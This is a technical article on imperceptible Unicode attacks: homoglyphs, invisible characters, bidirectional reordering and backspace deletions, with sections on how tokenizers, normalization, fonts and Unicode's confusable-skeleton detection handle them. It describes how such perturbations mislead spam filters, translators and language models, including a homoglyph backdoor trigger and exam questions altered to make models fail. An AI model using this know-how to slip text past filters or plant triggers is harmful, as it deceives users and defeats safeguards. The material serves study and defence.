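# Imperceptible Unicode Attacks: Homoglyphs, Invisible Characters and Reordering Controls

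## How computers store, display and read text

An imperceptible Unicode attack changes the stored characters of a text without changing its appearance on the screen enough for readers to notice. Unicode, the standard that most modern software uses for text, gives a number to each character of the world's writing systems. Programs search, compare, translate and filter text by working on those numbers, while people read the shapes that a font draws. Many different sequences of numbers can produce the same shapes, so a spam filter or a translation model may make mistakes on a message that looks ordinary to a person. A counterfeit domain name misleads the person instead, because the browser opens the address that the stored characters specify.

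Someone can write the word "paypal" with the Latin letter a, or replace both a's with the Cyrillic letter а, which is used in Russian. The two versions look alike in most fonts, but a computer stores them differently.

### Code points and bytes

Unicode assigns each character a number called a code point, written as U+ followed by hexadecimal digits (base 16, with the letters A to F for ten to fifteen). Latin a is U+0061 and Cyrillic а is U+0430. The range runs from U+0000 to U+10FFFF, for a total of 1,114,112 code points. The Unicode Consortium (2026), the non-profit body that maintains the standard, released version 18.0 in September, bringing the number of encoded characters to 172,808.

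Files and networks carry bytes, units of eight bits, so an encoding has to turn code points into bytes. The usual encoding is UTF-8. *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (Boucher, 2024), a Cambridge doctoral thesis on attacks through text encodings, cites a 2021 scan that found UTF-8 on 97% of the ten million most visited websites. UTF-8 uses one to four bytes per character. The 128 characters of ASCII, the older American code for unaccented letters, digits and common punctuation, take one byte each and keep their ASCII values.

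Cyrillic letters take two bytes. The first byte begins with the bits 110 and the second with 10, which leaves eleven bits for the code point. Hexadecimal 430 is 10000110000 in binary. Splitting this into groups of five and six bits, then putting 110 before the first group and 10 before the second, gives 11010000 10110000, or D0 B0 in hexadecimal.

| String | Code points | UTF-8 bytes |
|---|---|---|
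| paypal (Latin a) | U+0070 U+0061 U+0079 U+0070 U+0061 U+006C | 70 61 79 70 61 6C |
| pаypаl (Cyrillic а) | U+0070 U+0430 U+0079 U+0070 U+0430 U+006C | 70 D0 B0 79 70 D0 B0 6C |

Both strings have six characters, but the second is two bytes longer. A program that compares them byte by byte finds a mismatch at the second byte, and a plain search for one does not find the other. The program is behaving correctly, because the strings are different.

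### Glyphs, and why look-alike letters have separate codes

Rendering turns stored characters into shapes on a screen. According to Boucher, the software interprets the bytes as code points, looks up the characters, acts on any control characters, and displays a glyph, or shape, for each remaining character. A font is a collection of glyphs. The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, the chapter of the standard that sets out its design, leaves the shapes to font makers. One character can therefore have many glyphs, as an Arabic letter does depending on its place in the word, and two characters can share a glyph. If a font has no glyph for a character, most systems draw a box or a similar placeholder, so an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed has to avoid characters that the font lacks.

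Unicode avoids duplicates within a script, which is a set of letters that people use together in writing. The letter Y has the same code point in French, German and English text, and Chinese and Japanese share the code points of their common characters. But Unicode gives letters from different scripts separate code points even when they look alike. The Unicode Consortium acknowledges that Latin o, Cyrillic о and Greek omicron show little or no visible difference in most fonts. It keeps them separate because they belong to three scripts and many older encodings already distinguished them.

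Ken Whistler (2023), an editor of Unicode specifications, makes the case for keeping the scripts separate in more detail in a technical note for which he alone is responsible. His argument is partly historical. When the makers of early character sets added Greek or Cyrillic to a Latin set, they added the full alphabet and did not reuse Latin letters of the same shape. A universal standard that merged the scripts could not have exchanged data reliably with the data people had already stored.

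The other part concerns upper and lower case, and would apply even to an encoding designed from scratch. Latin B, Greek Β and Cyrillic В look the same as capitals, but their small forms are b, β and в. If the capitals shared one code, a program converting text to lower case would have to work out the alphabet from context. Whistler points to GSM 03.38, an encoding for mobile phones that merged the Greek capitals with their Latin look-alikes. It did this by leaving out lower-case Greek altogether, and such schemes never spread beyond their original narrow uses.

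So the look-alikes are a known drawback of a design chosen for good reasons. The Unicode Consortium cannot withdraw them, because its stability rules forbid removing a character or changing its code point.

### Characters with no shape

Unicode also contains invisible characters, most of which were included because some language needs them. Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left, but English words and numbers inside an Arabic sentence run from left to right. Unicode stores all of this text in logical order, which is roughly the order of typing, and a fixed set of rules called the Bidirectional Algorithm determines the order on the screen. Sometimes the letters alone do not determine the direction, so Unicode includes invisible control characters that let a writer set it explicitly.

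Other invisible characters control how letters join. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) gives a Persian example in which the same six letters mean "names" when written without a break and "a letter" (the kind sent by post) when a zero-width non-joiner, U+200C, stands between the fourth and the fifth. In Sinhala, the name Sri Lanka needs the opposite character, the zero-width joiner U+200D, and looks wrong without it. Between two Latin letters, these characters normally have no visible effect, but they remain in the stored text. Similarly, a zero-width space, U+200B, in the middle of "paypal" adds three bytes (E2 80 8B) but leaves no mark on the screen.

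Unicode also includes 65 control codes, such as backspace (U+0008), which were adopted for compatibility with earlier systems. Unicode leaves the meaning of most control codes to other standards, so programs differ in how they handle them.

### From characters to tokens

A language model processes text as tokens rather than glyphs, and tokens usually do not correspond to individual characters. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into these units and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up an embedding for each number, a list of values adjusted during training, and computes with those values. How the model processes the altered "paypal" depends on how the tokenizer splits it.

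The oldest method treats each word as a token. Its vocabulary is a list of words from the training text, and any word not on the list becomes a single placeholder, the unknown token. If "paypal" is on the list and the version with Cyrillic letters is not, the model receives a token with a learned meaning for the first and the unknown token for the second. Every unlisted word produces the same unknown token, so the model cannot recover the original word from it. Some of the surrounding software copies unknown words from input to output. This helps with rare names, but Boucher observes that it also gives attackers more opportunity. Google Translate, for instance, once translated the altered string as the Russian word for "father".

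Subword tokenizers came into use largely to handle unfamiliar words. Byte pair encoding, a method borrowed from data compression, starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in the training text, merges that pair into a new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. WordPiece, a related method, chooses its merges by a different rule. Common words end up as one token and rarer words as several. If a vocabulary contains the pieces "pay" and "pal", the ordinary spelling of "paypal" gives two tokens. Neither piece matches the altered spelling, because each contains a Latin a, so the tokenizer falls back on shorter pieces such as "p" and "yp", with the Cyrillic letter on its own between them. If the vocabulary does not contain the Cyrillic letter at all, the tokenizer again produces the unknown token, either for that one character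 or, in some implementations, for the whole word.

*Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), a study of attacks on automated fact-checking, identifies the same two outcomes, unknown tokens or incorrect subwords, for look-alike and invisible characters. An unknown token still carries some information, and the attack in *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) relies on this. Look-alike letters turn a stretch of text into a distinctive run of unknown tokens, which acts as a trigger for a model that an attacker has tampered with during training.

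Byte-level tokenizers do not need an unknown token. They apply the same merging procedure to UTF-8 bytes, starting from the 256 possible byte values. Every text is a sequence of bytes, so the vocabulary can represent any text without loss, if necessary one byte at a time. The altered "paypal" is still tokenized differently from the original. Its bytes are 70 D0 B0 79 70 D0 B0 6C, so a merge learned from the bytes of "pay" (70 61 79) does not apply. If the training text included enough Russian, D0 B0 will probably have become a single token for the Cyrillic letter. A rarer character may be split into single-byte tokens, each representing only part of the character. The model therefore receives a familiar word as a sequence of tokens that may have been rare in its training data.

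How much this matters depends on the model. A large model may have learned from its training data that Cyrillic а sometimes appears inside Latin words, and may respond sensibly. But it has to learn this, because the code points, bytes and token numbers don't record that Cyrillic а and Latin a look alike. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) noted that the neural systems of its day had "no built-in notion of visual character similarity" and either treated characters as discrete units or gave them embeddings that started from random values.

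### What normalization merges

Unicode treats some pairs of sequences as equivalent and defines a procedure, normalization, to convert them to one standard form. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) distinguishes two degrees of equivalence. Canonically equivalent sequences represent the same abstract character and should always look and behave the same. For example, é can be one code point (U+00E9) or a plain e followed by a combining accent (U+0065 U+0301). Compatibility equivalence is looser and covers variants that may look different, such as superscript digits, the joined "fi" of printed books, and full-width Latin letters, which came into Unicode from East Asian character sets and are as wide as a Chinese character.

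Unicode defines four normalization forms. Form D (NFD) splits characters into their canonical components and puts combining marks in a fixed order. Form C (NFC) does the same, then recombines the components where a single character exists for them. NFKD and NFKC, where the K stands for compatibility, work like NFD and NFC but also replace compatibility variants with their ordinary counterparts.

| Form | é (U+00E9) | Full-width ａ (U+FF41) | Cyrillic а (U+0430) |
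|---|---|---|---|
| NFD | U+0065 U+0301 | U+FF41 | U+0430 |
| NFC | U+00E9 | U+FF41 | U+0430 |
| NFKD | U+0065 U+0301 | U+0061 | U+0430 |
| NFKC | U+00E9 | U+0061 | U+0430 |

NFKC therefore turns a "paypal" written with full-width letters into the ordinary one but leaves the Cyrillic version unchanged. Normalization is based on a character's identity rather than its appearance. A full-width ａ is a Latin a in a different width, whereas a Cyrillic а is a different letter, even though it is harder to spot. For this reason among others, normalization is not a full defence. The Unicode Consortium also warns against applying the two K forms blindly to arbitrary text, because they erase distinctions that may carry meaning. For example, NFKC turns 2⁵ into 25.

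### Adversarial examples and the four kinds of perturbation

In machine learning, an adversarial example is an input that someone has constructed to make a trained model give a wrong output. Early research was on images, where an attacker can change many pixel values by amounts too small to see. Text had no obvious equivalent, because a letter cannot change by a tiny amount. Attackers had to use misspellings, synonyms or paraphrases, which readers can notice and which may alter the meaning. Changing the code points without visibly changing the text avoids both problems and requires little knowledge of the language.

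Attackers also differ in how much they know about their target. In a white-box attack, they have the model itself and can calculate which changes will increase its error. In a black-box attack, they have only the system's outputs. They can submit an input, look at the answer and any confidence score, and try again, or they can prepare the input on a different model and hope that the effect carries over. Anyone attacking a commercial service over the internet is in this black-box position. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) assumes the same position in its tests of four kinds of perturbation, which are deliberate changes to stored text.

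- A homoglyph perturbation replaces a character with another whose glyph is the same or very close, as with Cyrillic а for Latin a.
- An invisible-character perturbation inserts a valid character that normally draws no shape, such as the zero-width space.
- A reordering perturbation uses direction controls, such as the right-to-left override U+202E, so that characters stored in one order appear on the screen in another.
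- A deletion perturbation adds extra characters together with a control such as backspace, which some displays resolve by removing the extra text from view while it remains in the stored string.

*What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) applies the same four kinds of alteration to program code that a user submits to GPT models. An alteration also has to reach its target intact and display properly there. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested this for text messages and found that homoglyphs and invisible characters arrived intact over both SMS and its successor RCS, and looked the same on Android phones and iPhones. The study used only those two kinds of imperceptible attack.

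## When two strings count as looking the same

All four kinds of perturbation depend on the reader seeing nothing wrong, which depends on the display as well as the string. Boucher and colleagues call a perturbation imperceptible if either a "standards-compliant rendering engine" shows the altered string exactly as it shows the original, or the visible change is subtle enough to "go unnoticed by the average human reader using common fonts". In the second case, they allow human judgement to be replaced by a computer vision model that cannot tell images of the two strings apart, or by a limit on how much the images differ pixel by pixel.

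Researchers can count two strings as looking the same if their rendered pixels are identical, if the pixels differ only slightly, or if readers don't notice a difference. These three tests can give different results for the same pair of strings.

### Pixels and people

Identical pixels are the strictest standard. If a program draws both strings in the same font, at the same size and in the same window, and every pixel matches, nobody can tell them apart by looking. The check takes little effort and needs no volunteers, but its result holds only for that combination of program, font and settings.

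A pixel limit tolerates small differences. Suzuki, Chiba and colleagues (2019), in *ShamFinder*, a study of look-alike domain names, applied one to single characters. They drew each character in black and white on a grid of 32 by 32 pixels and counted the pixels that differed between two images:

Δ = Σ |I₁(i, j) − I₂(i, j)|

Here I₁(i, j) and I₂(i, j) are the values, 0 or 1, of the pixel at position (i, j) in each image, and Δ = 0 means the images are identical. The researchers accepted a pair as homoglyphs if at most 4 of the 1,024 pixels differed (Δ ≤ 4), a cut-off that fitted the similarity ratings they collected from crowd workers.

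A pixel count gives every pixel the same weight, unlike human vision. An accent adds only a few pixels to a letter, and most of the look-alikes this method found for o were accented forms of o. Many readers would spot the accent in "facébook". But hardly anyone would notice a whole line of text shifted one pixel to the right, which changes many pixels. A fixed limit also works badly for tiny marks, since two different punctuation marks can have so few black pixels that they fall within the limit. Suzuki and colleagues removed characters with fewer than ten black pixels.

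A vision model can compare characters more subtly, but someone still has to choose the threshold. *Weaponizing Unicodes with Deep Learning* (2020) compared 116,294 characters on a similarity scale from −1 to 1. With a handpicked threshold of 0.93, the model predicted 8,452 homoglyphs that the Unicode Consortium had not recorded. The paper acknowledges that some were false positives, and that native users of the scripts might not find the pairs confusing.

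Only an experiment with readers tests the second part of the definition directly. According to *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023), researchers use substitutes because such experiments are slow and expensive. For photographs, the size of the pixel change is a reasonable substitute. Text has no equally good measure, so researchers usually restrict the kinds of change an attack may make and limit the distance between the original and the result.

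Studies also differ in how alike two characters must look. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* used only characters that Unicode lists as intended to share a glyph. It excluded characters that people might merely confuse, because their likeness depends on the font and is partly subjective. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026), which altered exam questions to make language models fail on them, required only that people could still read the characters easily. One of its candidate replacements for the digit 7 looks quite different from an ordinary 7. Legibility is a weaker requirement than imperceptibility, because a student could read such a character easily and still notice that something was odd.

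### What the font controls

Whether two characters look the same depends on the font, which supplies their shapes. A designer may use one outline for Latin a and Cyrillic а, or draw them slightly differently. If the font has no Cyrillic letters, the program may borrow one from another font, perhaps with thicker strokes, or draw a box. Boucher and colleagues give the example of Linear B, a script of ancient Greece that fonts for modern languages are unlikely to include. A box fails all three tests, even though the same stored string passes on a computer with a fuller font.

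Invisible characters should be more predictable. The Unicode Consortium's *Display of Unsupported Characters* advises programs to draw nothing, and leave no gap, for any "default ignorable" character they do not support, a class that includes the zero-width characters. Boucher and colleagues point out that a font designer could still print the code number in place of each invisible character, but expect common fonts to respect the intention of the standard.

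An invisible character can change how the text around it looks. The zero-width non-joiner prevents two letters from joining, so inserting it between the f and i in "file" changes the word's appearance in a font that merges those letters into one shape. The zero-width space marks a point where a line may break. Inside a long word, it may have no visible effect in a wide window but move part of the word to the next line in a narrow one.

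Two strings can also look the same in one application and different in another, because many text editors can mark characters that a web page would hide. In 2014 the Mozilla developer Robert O'Callahan described a setting that hid control characters on ordinary web pages but showed them in developer tools, plain text files and text boxes. A string could therefore look normal on a page but reveal its control characters when the user pasted it into a form in the same browser.

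### What the display software controls

In reordering, the Bidirectional Algorithm determines where letters and digits appear on the line, and the font draws them the same way in any position. If the stored text contains a right-to-left override followed by 4321, a program that implements the algorithm shows 1234 in any font that has digits, while one that ignores the override shows 4321. Boucher and colleagues report that implementations sometimes handle particular control sequences differently, although most mature ones behave alike. They tested their reorderings in Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is based.

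They also describe deletion perturbations as independent of the font and, in general, of the platform. The claim about platforms is too broad, because terminals and browsers handle backspaces differently. In a terminal, a backspace moves the cursor back one place, and the next character overwrites whatever was there, so an x followed by a backspace in the middle of "paypal" disappears. At the end of the line, the x may remain because nothing overwrites it.

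A web page has no such cursor. CSS, the standard for the appearance of web pages, once required browsers to ignore most control characters when drawing text. Mozilla's *Bug 1148903* records a decision to reverse this and require a visible symbol. The x stays on the page under both rules, but under the newer one the backspace also appears as a symbol.

Browsers were slow to adopt the rule that control characters should be visible. Maxfield (2015), in *Control characters (Unicode category Cc) should be rendered visibly*, requested it for WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari, but the patches there date from August 2021. Quan (2017), in *[css-text] Control characters*, thought that no browser was following the rule yet. In 2022 a Firefox developer who posts as jfkthame noted that in Chrome's engine the result still depended on the font, which might draw nothing, a box or some other symbol.

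Requiring a "standards-compliant" display does not settle whether two strings look the same. A terminal and a browser can both follow the rules for their own kind of display, but only the terminal hides the deletion. The definition also leaves open how many compliant displays must agree. Almost any perturbation that works somewhere qualifies if one display is enough, but very few qualify if all must agree, since a font may legitimately give an invisible character a visible shape. A claim that a change is imperceptible is therefore precise only if it specifies the program, the font and the settings.

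### GNU Unifont as the yardstick in 2021

In their experiments, Boucher and colleagues judged visibility by the glyphs in GNU Unifont, a free bitmap font. They chose it because it covers much of Unicode, comes with common operating systems and resembles other common fonts. Its wide coverage reduces the number of placeholder boxes, and other researchers can redraw the same examples because the font is free. In 2019, Suzuki and colleagues found that Unifont had glyphs for only 52,457 of the 123,006 characters permitted in domain names, but that its coverage was still much broader than that of proprietary fonts.

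Two strings that look the same in one font may look different in another. Unifont draws most characters on a grid of 16 by 16 pixels or smaller, where small differences between letters can disappear. Those differences may be visible in the smoother fonts used on phones or in print, although the text-message study described earlier found none on the phones it tested.

Some altered sentences also failed the identical-pixel test in Unifont itself. Boucher and colleagues rendered their altered sentences in the font and ran optical character recognition (OCR), which converts images of text back into characters. OCR misread homoglyphs more often than unaltered text. Identical images would have produced identical readings, so at least some of the homoglyphs must have rendered slightly differently from the characters they replaced. Sentences containing those homoglyphs can satisfy only the second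 part of the definition, which depends on readers.

The deletion images also show only what a reader would see on a display that obeys backspaces, because the researchers used Python code to carry out the control sequences before drawing the text. They don't show how the text would look in a browser that leaves the extra letters in place.

Even naming the font leaves some doubt, because Unifont comes in several versions. A note by Hardy (2008) distinguishes a full version with extra graphics from one for "ordinary text rendering". A later README, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, lists a "sample" version that includes glyphs for nonprinting characters. A zero-width space could be invisible in the ordinary version but visible in the sample version. Boucher and colleagues do not name a version when they explain their choice of font.

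### The screening of 235 code points

Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026) checked a broader set of invisible characters in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, first released in October 2025. They wanted to mark documents invisibly so that the owners could later detect whether someone had trained a language model on them. They tested all 235 code points in Unicode's "Control" and "Format" categories (65 control codes and 170 format characters). They displayed each one in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file (a plain-text table), and rejected any that drew a shape or disturbed the layout. They then put the remaining 130 into PDFs and web pages.

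| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Terminal, text document and CSV file | 130 of 235 stayed invisible |
| PDF using the font DejaVu Sans | 20 of 130 stayed invisible and extractable |
| PDF using Helvetica | 2 of 130 preserved |
| Copying those 20 from a PDF viewer | Evince and Gmail kept 20, Chrome 19, Acrobat Reader 6, Firefox none |
| LinkedIn, Reddit, Wikipedia and GitHub | All 130 recoverable |

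Invisibility in three simple settings was thus a poor guide to what happened in a PDF. However, a character could fail the PDF test either by becoming visible or by getting lost, while the website results only show whether characters survived. Li and colleagues warn that invisibility "may be context-dependent" and do not claim that the 130 characters are invisible everywhere.

The screening rejected the right-to-left override, which visibly reverses the text after it when added to ordinary text. An attacker can still use it imperceptibly, because a reordering perturbation also stores the affected letters in reverse, so they appear on screen in their original order. The screening tested characters one at a time, but imperceptibility depends on the whole altered string. It also left out invisible characters in other Unicode categories, such as the variation selectors, which choose between alternative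 forms of the preceding character.

### Copied text and spoken text

Copying normally transfers the stored characters, so a perturbation can follow the text into another program, where a new font and new settings may make it visible. Deletions are an exception because most systems leave the deleted text out of the clipboard, according to Boucher and colleagues. Copying from PDFs is unreliable, as the table shows. Boucher put 1,000 invisible characters into a chapter title of his thesis and warned readers that some PDF viewers would strip them out. Someone who retypes a word from the screen unknowingly removes the perturbation by typing the ordinary letters they see.

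A screen reader may render two identical-looking strings differently, because it generally converts the characters, not the image, into speech or braille. Depending on the software and the voice, it may mispronounce a word that contains a Cyrillic letter, spell it out or read it normally. It could read a reordered account number as 4321 while the screen shows 1234. Boucher and colleagues define imperceptibility by what appears on the screen and report no tests with screen readers, so their results may not hold for blind users.

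### Whether readers notice

There is little direct evidence about what readers notice. Boucher and colleagues rely on how software displays the text and report no experiment with readers. *Fall of Giants* (2021), which identified 24 zero-width characters that could disrupt language software, likewise assumes that people cannot perceive them. This assumption is sound when the pixels are identical, but it may not hold for homoglyphs that are only close matches, or for invisible characters that change how letters join or where a line breaks.

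In one of the closest experiments, Suzuki and colleagues showed crowd workers two characters side by side and asked whether they were distinct or confusing. Comparing two isolated letters on request is a different task from reading a message. They also discarded all answers from any worker who called two identical glyphs distinct. That makes sense as a check on careless workers, but a study of whether people notice differences would have to count such answers as false alarms.

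*FontCode* (2017) hid information in documents by slightly changing the shapes of letters. In one study, crowd workers judged altered letters against a standard font. In another, they judged how the changes affected the look of a paragraph, which is closer to ordinary reading. But *FontCode* altered glyphs without substituting code points, and the paragraph study didn't test whether readers suspected anything.

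In a direct test, people would read altered and unaltered passages for some ordinary purpose, then say whether anything had looked wrong. Their answers about the unaltered passages would show how often people raise false alarms. Comparing them with a second group, warned in advance, would show how much knowing about the trick protects people.

Such a test would also show how many changes an attacker can safely make. Boucher argues that a larger perturbation budget does not make an attack on text more noticeable, as it can with images. That is true if every change leaves the pixels identical, but with near matches the risk grows with each substitution. If a reader has a probability p of noticing each substitution, independently of the others, the chance of noticing at least one of b substitutions is 1 − (1 − p)^b. If p were 5%, five substitutions would give a 23% chance of discovery, and ten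 a 40% chance. The real chance could be higher, because a reader who spots one odd letter is likely to look more closely at the rest.

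## Homoglyphs and how software detects confusable characters

To block look-alike usernames, a website needs a rule that a program can apply in a fraction of a second. The Unicode Consortium supplies a table of similar characters and a procedure for using it. Researchers have also written programs that compare images of characters. These programs find many pairs that the table omits, but it is harder to tell how many of those pairs would fool anyone.

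### Homoglyph, homograph and confusable

A homoglyph is a single character that looks like another, as Cyrillic а looks like Latin a. A homograph is a whole string that looks like another string, such as "pаypаl" with Cyrillic letters. (Linguists use the word differently, for words that share a spelling but not a meaning.) A confusable is a character that Unicode's security data list as easily mistaken for another character or sequence. Usage varies, though. *Weaponizing Unicodes with Deep Learning* treats "homograph" and "confusable" as synonyms, and Unicode calls whole strings confusable as well as characters. Unicode's data also omit some homoglyphs and include some pairs that look quite different in many fonts.

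Confusable characters are older than Unicode. In many sans-serif fonts, capital I and small l are the same vertical stroke, and the digit 1 looks similar. Many early typewriters had no key for 1, so typists used the small l. The letters r and n side by side resemble m, so "modern" can pass for "modem" in small type. All of these characters are in ASCII, so a site that accepts only ASCII names can still have lookalike names. A program that compares two names letter by letter also misses the rn case, because the names have different lengths.

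### How a program computes a skeleton

Unicode Technical Standard 39 (version 18, August 2026) sets out the detection method. Its file confusables.txt gives each listed character a prototype, the character or sequence that represents everything resembling it. The prototype of Cyrillic с (U+0441) is Latin c, and the prototype of œ is the sequence o, e. A character that is not in the file is its own prototype. Replacing each character in a string with its prototype produces the string's skeleton, and two strings are confusable if their skeletons are identical.

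For ordinary left-to-right text, the Unicode Consortium defines four steps:

1. Convert the string to NFD, which splits accented letters into a base letter and combining marks.
2. Remove the default ignorable characters, such as the zero-width space.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype.
4. Convert the result to NFD again, because the prototypes may bring in characters that need splitting or marks that need reordering.

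Someone could register a name that displays as "paypa1", with a Cyrillic а in second place, followed by a zero-width space, and the digit 1 at the end.

| Stage | Suspect name | Ordinary "paypal" |
|---|---|---|
| Stored text | U+0070 U+0430 U+200B U+0079 U+0070 U+0061 U+0031 | U+0070 U+0061 U+0079 U+0070 U+0061 U+006C |
| After step 1 | No change | No change |
| After step 2 | U+0070 U+0430 U+0079 U+0070 U+0061 U+0031 | No change |
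| After step 3 | U+0070 U+0061 U+0079 U+0070 U+0061 U+006C | No change |
| After step 4 | No change | No change |

Step 3 turns the Cyrillic letter into Latin a and the digit into l. Both names then have the skeleton "paypal", so they are confusable. Multi-character prototypes handle the rn problem the same way. If the prototype of m is "rn", then "modern" and "modem" both become "rnodern".

The full procedure also accounts for text direction. Before the four steps, the program puts the characters in the order they would appear on screen, moves combining marks back behind their base letters, and swaps mirrored characters such as brackets. A right-to-left override followed by "lapyap" displays as "paypal", and the reordering gives it the skeleton "paypal" as well. Without the reordering, the skeleton would be "lapyap" and the program would find no match. The result can depend on the direction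 of the surrounding paragraph, so the standard defines separate comparisons for left-to-right and right-to-left display.

To save time, version 18 lets a program skip the reordering in a left-to-right paragraph if the string has no characters from the two classes that cover Hebrew and Arabic letters. The override belongs to a class of its own, so a program using this shortcut would skip the reordering for "lapyap" and miss the match. The Unicode Consortium (2026) lists a correction among its November committee actions. Version 19 is to add the override's class and three others to those the program must check for before skipping the reordering.

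Some software implements only part of the method. RubyDoc.info's *Unicode::Confusable* page describes a Ruby library that follows the four steps but does not support the direction rules. *confusable detection without nfkc*, a blog post by the developer Paul Wood (paultendo), describes a simpler Python library that looks up each character separately without computing a skeleton. A registration package for Django websites uses this library to check usernames and email addresses.

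### Checking which scripts a string uses

Matching skeletons show that two strings look alike, but not which, if either, is suspicious. Unicode's other tests therefore check which scripts a string uses. Most letters belong to one script, while digits, hyphens and other shared characters count as belonging to every script. A string is single-script if at least one script includes all its characters, and mixed-script otherwise. The rule allows for languages that normally combine scripts, so a Japanese word written in both hiragana and katakana, the two Japanese syllabaries, counts as single-script.

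The standard uses these script sets to sort pairs of confusable strings into classes.

| Pair | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| paypal and paypa1 | Single-script confusables | Latin covers both strings |
| paypal and pаypаl (two Cyrillic letters) | Mixed-script confusables | The second string has no script that covers it, so the two have none in common |
| scope and ѕсоре (all Cyrillic) | Whole-script confusables, a subclass of mixed-script | Each string keeps to one script, but the scripts differ |

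Whole-script pairs are the hardest to judge, because neither string looks irregular by itself. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of "circle", which has a look-alike made entirely of Cyrillic letters. The Latin version belongs under .com and the Cyrillic one under .рф, Russia's Cyrillic domain ending. A browser might reasonably warn the user if the endings were swapped. But so many Latin and Cyrillic letters look alike that a program flagging every string with a whole-script look-alike would flag many legitimate words.

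The standard also defines six restriction levels for usernames, domain names and other identifiers. Each level accepts everything that the level above it in the table accepts.

| Level | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ASCII-Only | ASCII characters | paypa1 |
| Single Script | Any one script | ѕсоре in Cyrillic |
| Highly Restrictive | Latin together with the scripts of Japanese, Korean or Chinese | Tシャツ, Japanese for "T-shirt" |
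| Moderately Restrictive | Latin with one other script in wide modern use, except Cyrillic or Greek | Latin with Hebrew |
| Minimally Restrictive | Any mixture of scripts | Toys-Я-Us, pаypаl |
| Unrestricted | Characters outside the approved set as well | paypal with a zero-width space inside |

The approved set is Unicode's recommended list of characters for identifiers, or an application's own version of it. Unicode's list leaves out invisible characters and characters from scripts that few people use today.

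A restriction level applies to each string on its own, without comparing it to anything it might imitate. "Paypa1" therefore passes the strictest level and Cyrillic "ѕсоре" passes the next, while the harmless "Toys-Я-Us" is first allowed at the fifth. Preventing impersonation also requires the skeleton comparison. The standard also recommends checking for digits from more than one number system, since the Bengali digit four (৪) looks like an 8.

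### Why a skeleton cannot replace the text

Skeletons make comparison fast. A site with a million usernames can store the skeleton of each in an index and check a new name with a single search. Google Chrome compares skeletons when it decides how to display a domain name.

The same replacements would ruin the text for reading. "Route 11" becomes "Route ll". A Russian word can become a mix of Latin and Cyrillic, because only the Cyrillic letters with Latin look-alikes are replaced. The Consortium calls the result "a hodgepodge of different scripts" and warns developers not to use the mappings to normalize identifiers. Cleaning text before a model reads it is a different task, because the output has to remain usable language.

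Skeletons are also unsuitable for permanent storage, because a character's prototype may change from one version of the table to the next. A site can safely index skeletons only if it also keeps the original names and rebuilds the index after each update. Two systems can exchange skeletons only if both use the same version of Unicode.

Mixing the table with other kinds of normalization causes subtler errors. In the Unicode Consortium's *Accumulated Feedback on PRI #540* (2026), Wood listed 31 characters for which the table and NFKC give different letters or digits. One is ſ, the long s of old printed books. NFKC turns it into s because it is a form of s, while the table maps it to f because it looks like an f. A program that applies NFKC first will read "ſacebook" as "sacebook" and find no match with "facebook". This is harmless if the site then displays "sacebook", but harmful if it still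 displays the original. Wood considered the table's mappings correct as judgements of appearance and asked only for a warning to developers.

### Similarity comes in degrees

The skeleton method gives a yes-or-no answer, and its matches are transitive. If X matches Y and Y matches Z, then X matches Z, because all three have the same skeleton. Visual similarity is not always transitive. Under the four-pixel limit that Suzuki and colleagues used, X can match Y and Y can match Z even though X and Z differ in eight pixels.

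Their crowd workers rated pairs of characters from 1 ("very distinct") to 5 ("very confusing"). Pairs that differed in four pixels had an average score of 3.57 and a median of 4. At five pixels, the average fell to 2.57 and the median to 2. Two characters that most people would tell apart can therefore be linked through a third that is similar enough to each of them.

The Consortium accepts such oddities in return for speed. Its table treats the Turkish dotless ı as equivalent to i because the two look the same under an accent, though they look different without one. The Consortium considered measuring how similar characters are, but rejected this because it would be slower to compute and need more data. A program would also have to compare each new name with many others instead of running a single search.

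Differences between fonts also make a fixed table less reliable. The table's compilers gathered candidates from programs that searched fonts for shared glyphs, from lists by volunteers, and from Unicode's own compatibility mappings. They then discarded pairs that always looked distinct at common sizes in a set of common fonts, and applied transitivity to the rest. A pair that looked alike in only one font could therefore stay in the table and cause false alarms for readers who use another.

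Two measurements of how alike the listed pairs look gave different results. Suzuki and colleagues showed workers 30 look-alikes of lower-case Latin letters from the table. The median score was 4, or "confusing", although workers called a few of the pairs very distinct. Wood used the structural similarity index, a standard image measure on which 1 means identical. Writing as paultendo in *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*, he reported that only 49 of 1,418 listed pairs scored 0.7 or more across 230 fonts. The samples differ, so the results are not directly comparable. But Wood didn't test the 0.7 cut-off on people, and the workers' answers suggest that it is too strict a test of what confuses them.

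### Comparing pictures of the characters

ShamFinder, a system by Suzuki and colleagues, generates its own list of homoglyphs by comparing characters pixel by pixel. It compared every pair among the 52,457 characters that are allowed in domain names and included in GNU Unifont, which took 10.9 hours on one server. The method involves no training, and anyone can repeat it when Unicode adds characters.

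ShamFinder's list had little in common with Unicode's. Its 13,208 pairs included only 127 of the 627 pairs that Unicode's reviewers had accepted and that were usable in domain names. For the letter o, ShamFinder listed 40 look-alikes and Unicode listed 34, but only five were on both lists. Unicode's were mostly other round characters rather than accented forms of o.

Unicode's skeleton procedure does not catch the accents because its first step, NFD, splits é into e and a combining accent before the program consults the table. The accent stays in the skeleton, so "facébook" and "facebook" don't match. The Consortium believes accents are especially confusing to readers who don't know what the marks mean in a particular language.

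ShamFinder's total overstates its advantage. Korean syllables make up 8,787 of the 12,686 characters on its list, or 69%. Many Korean syllables differ by one short stroke, which takes up very few pixels in Unifont. Korean readers have practice in noticing such strokes. The crowd workers rated only look-alikes of Latin letters, so nobody knows how many of the Korean pairs would deceive those readers.

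Suzuki and colleagues also searched 955,512 internationalized .com names for imitations of the 10,000 most popular .com sites.

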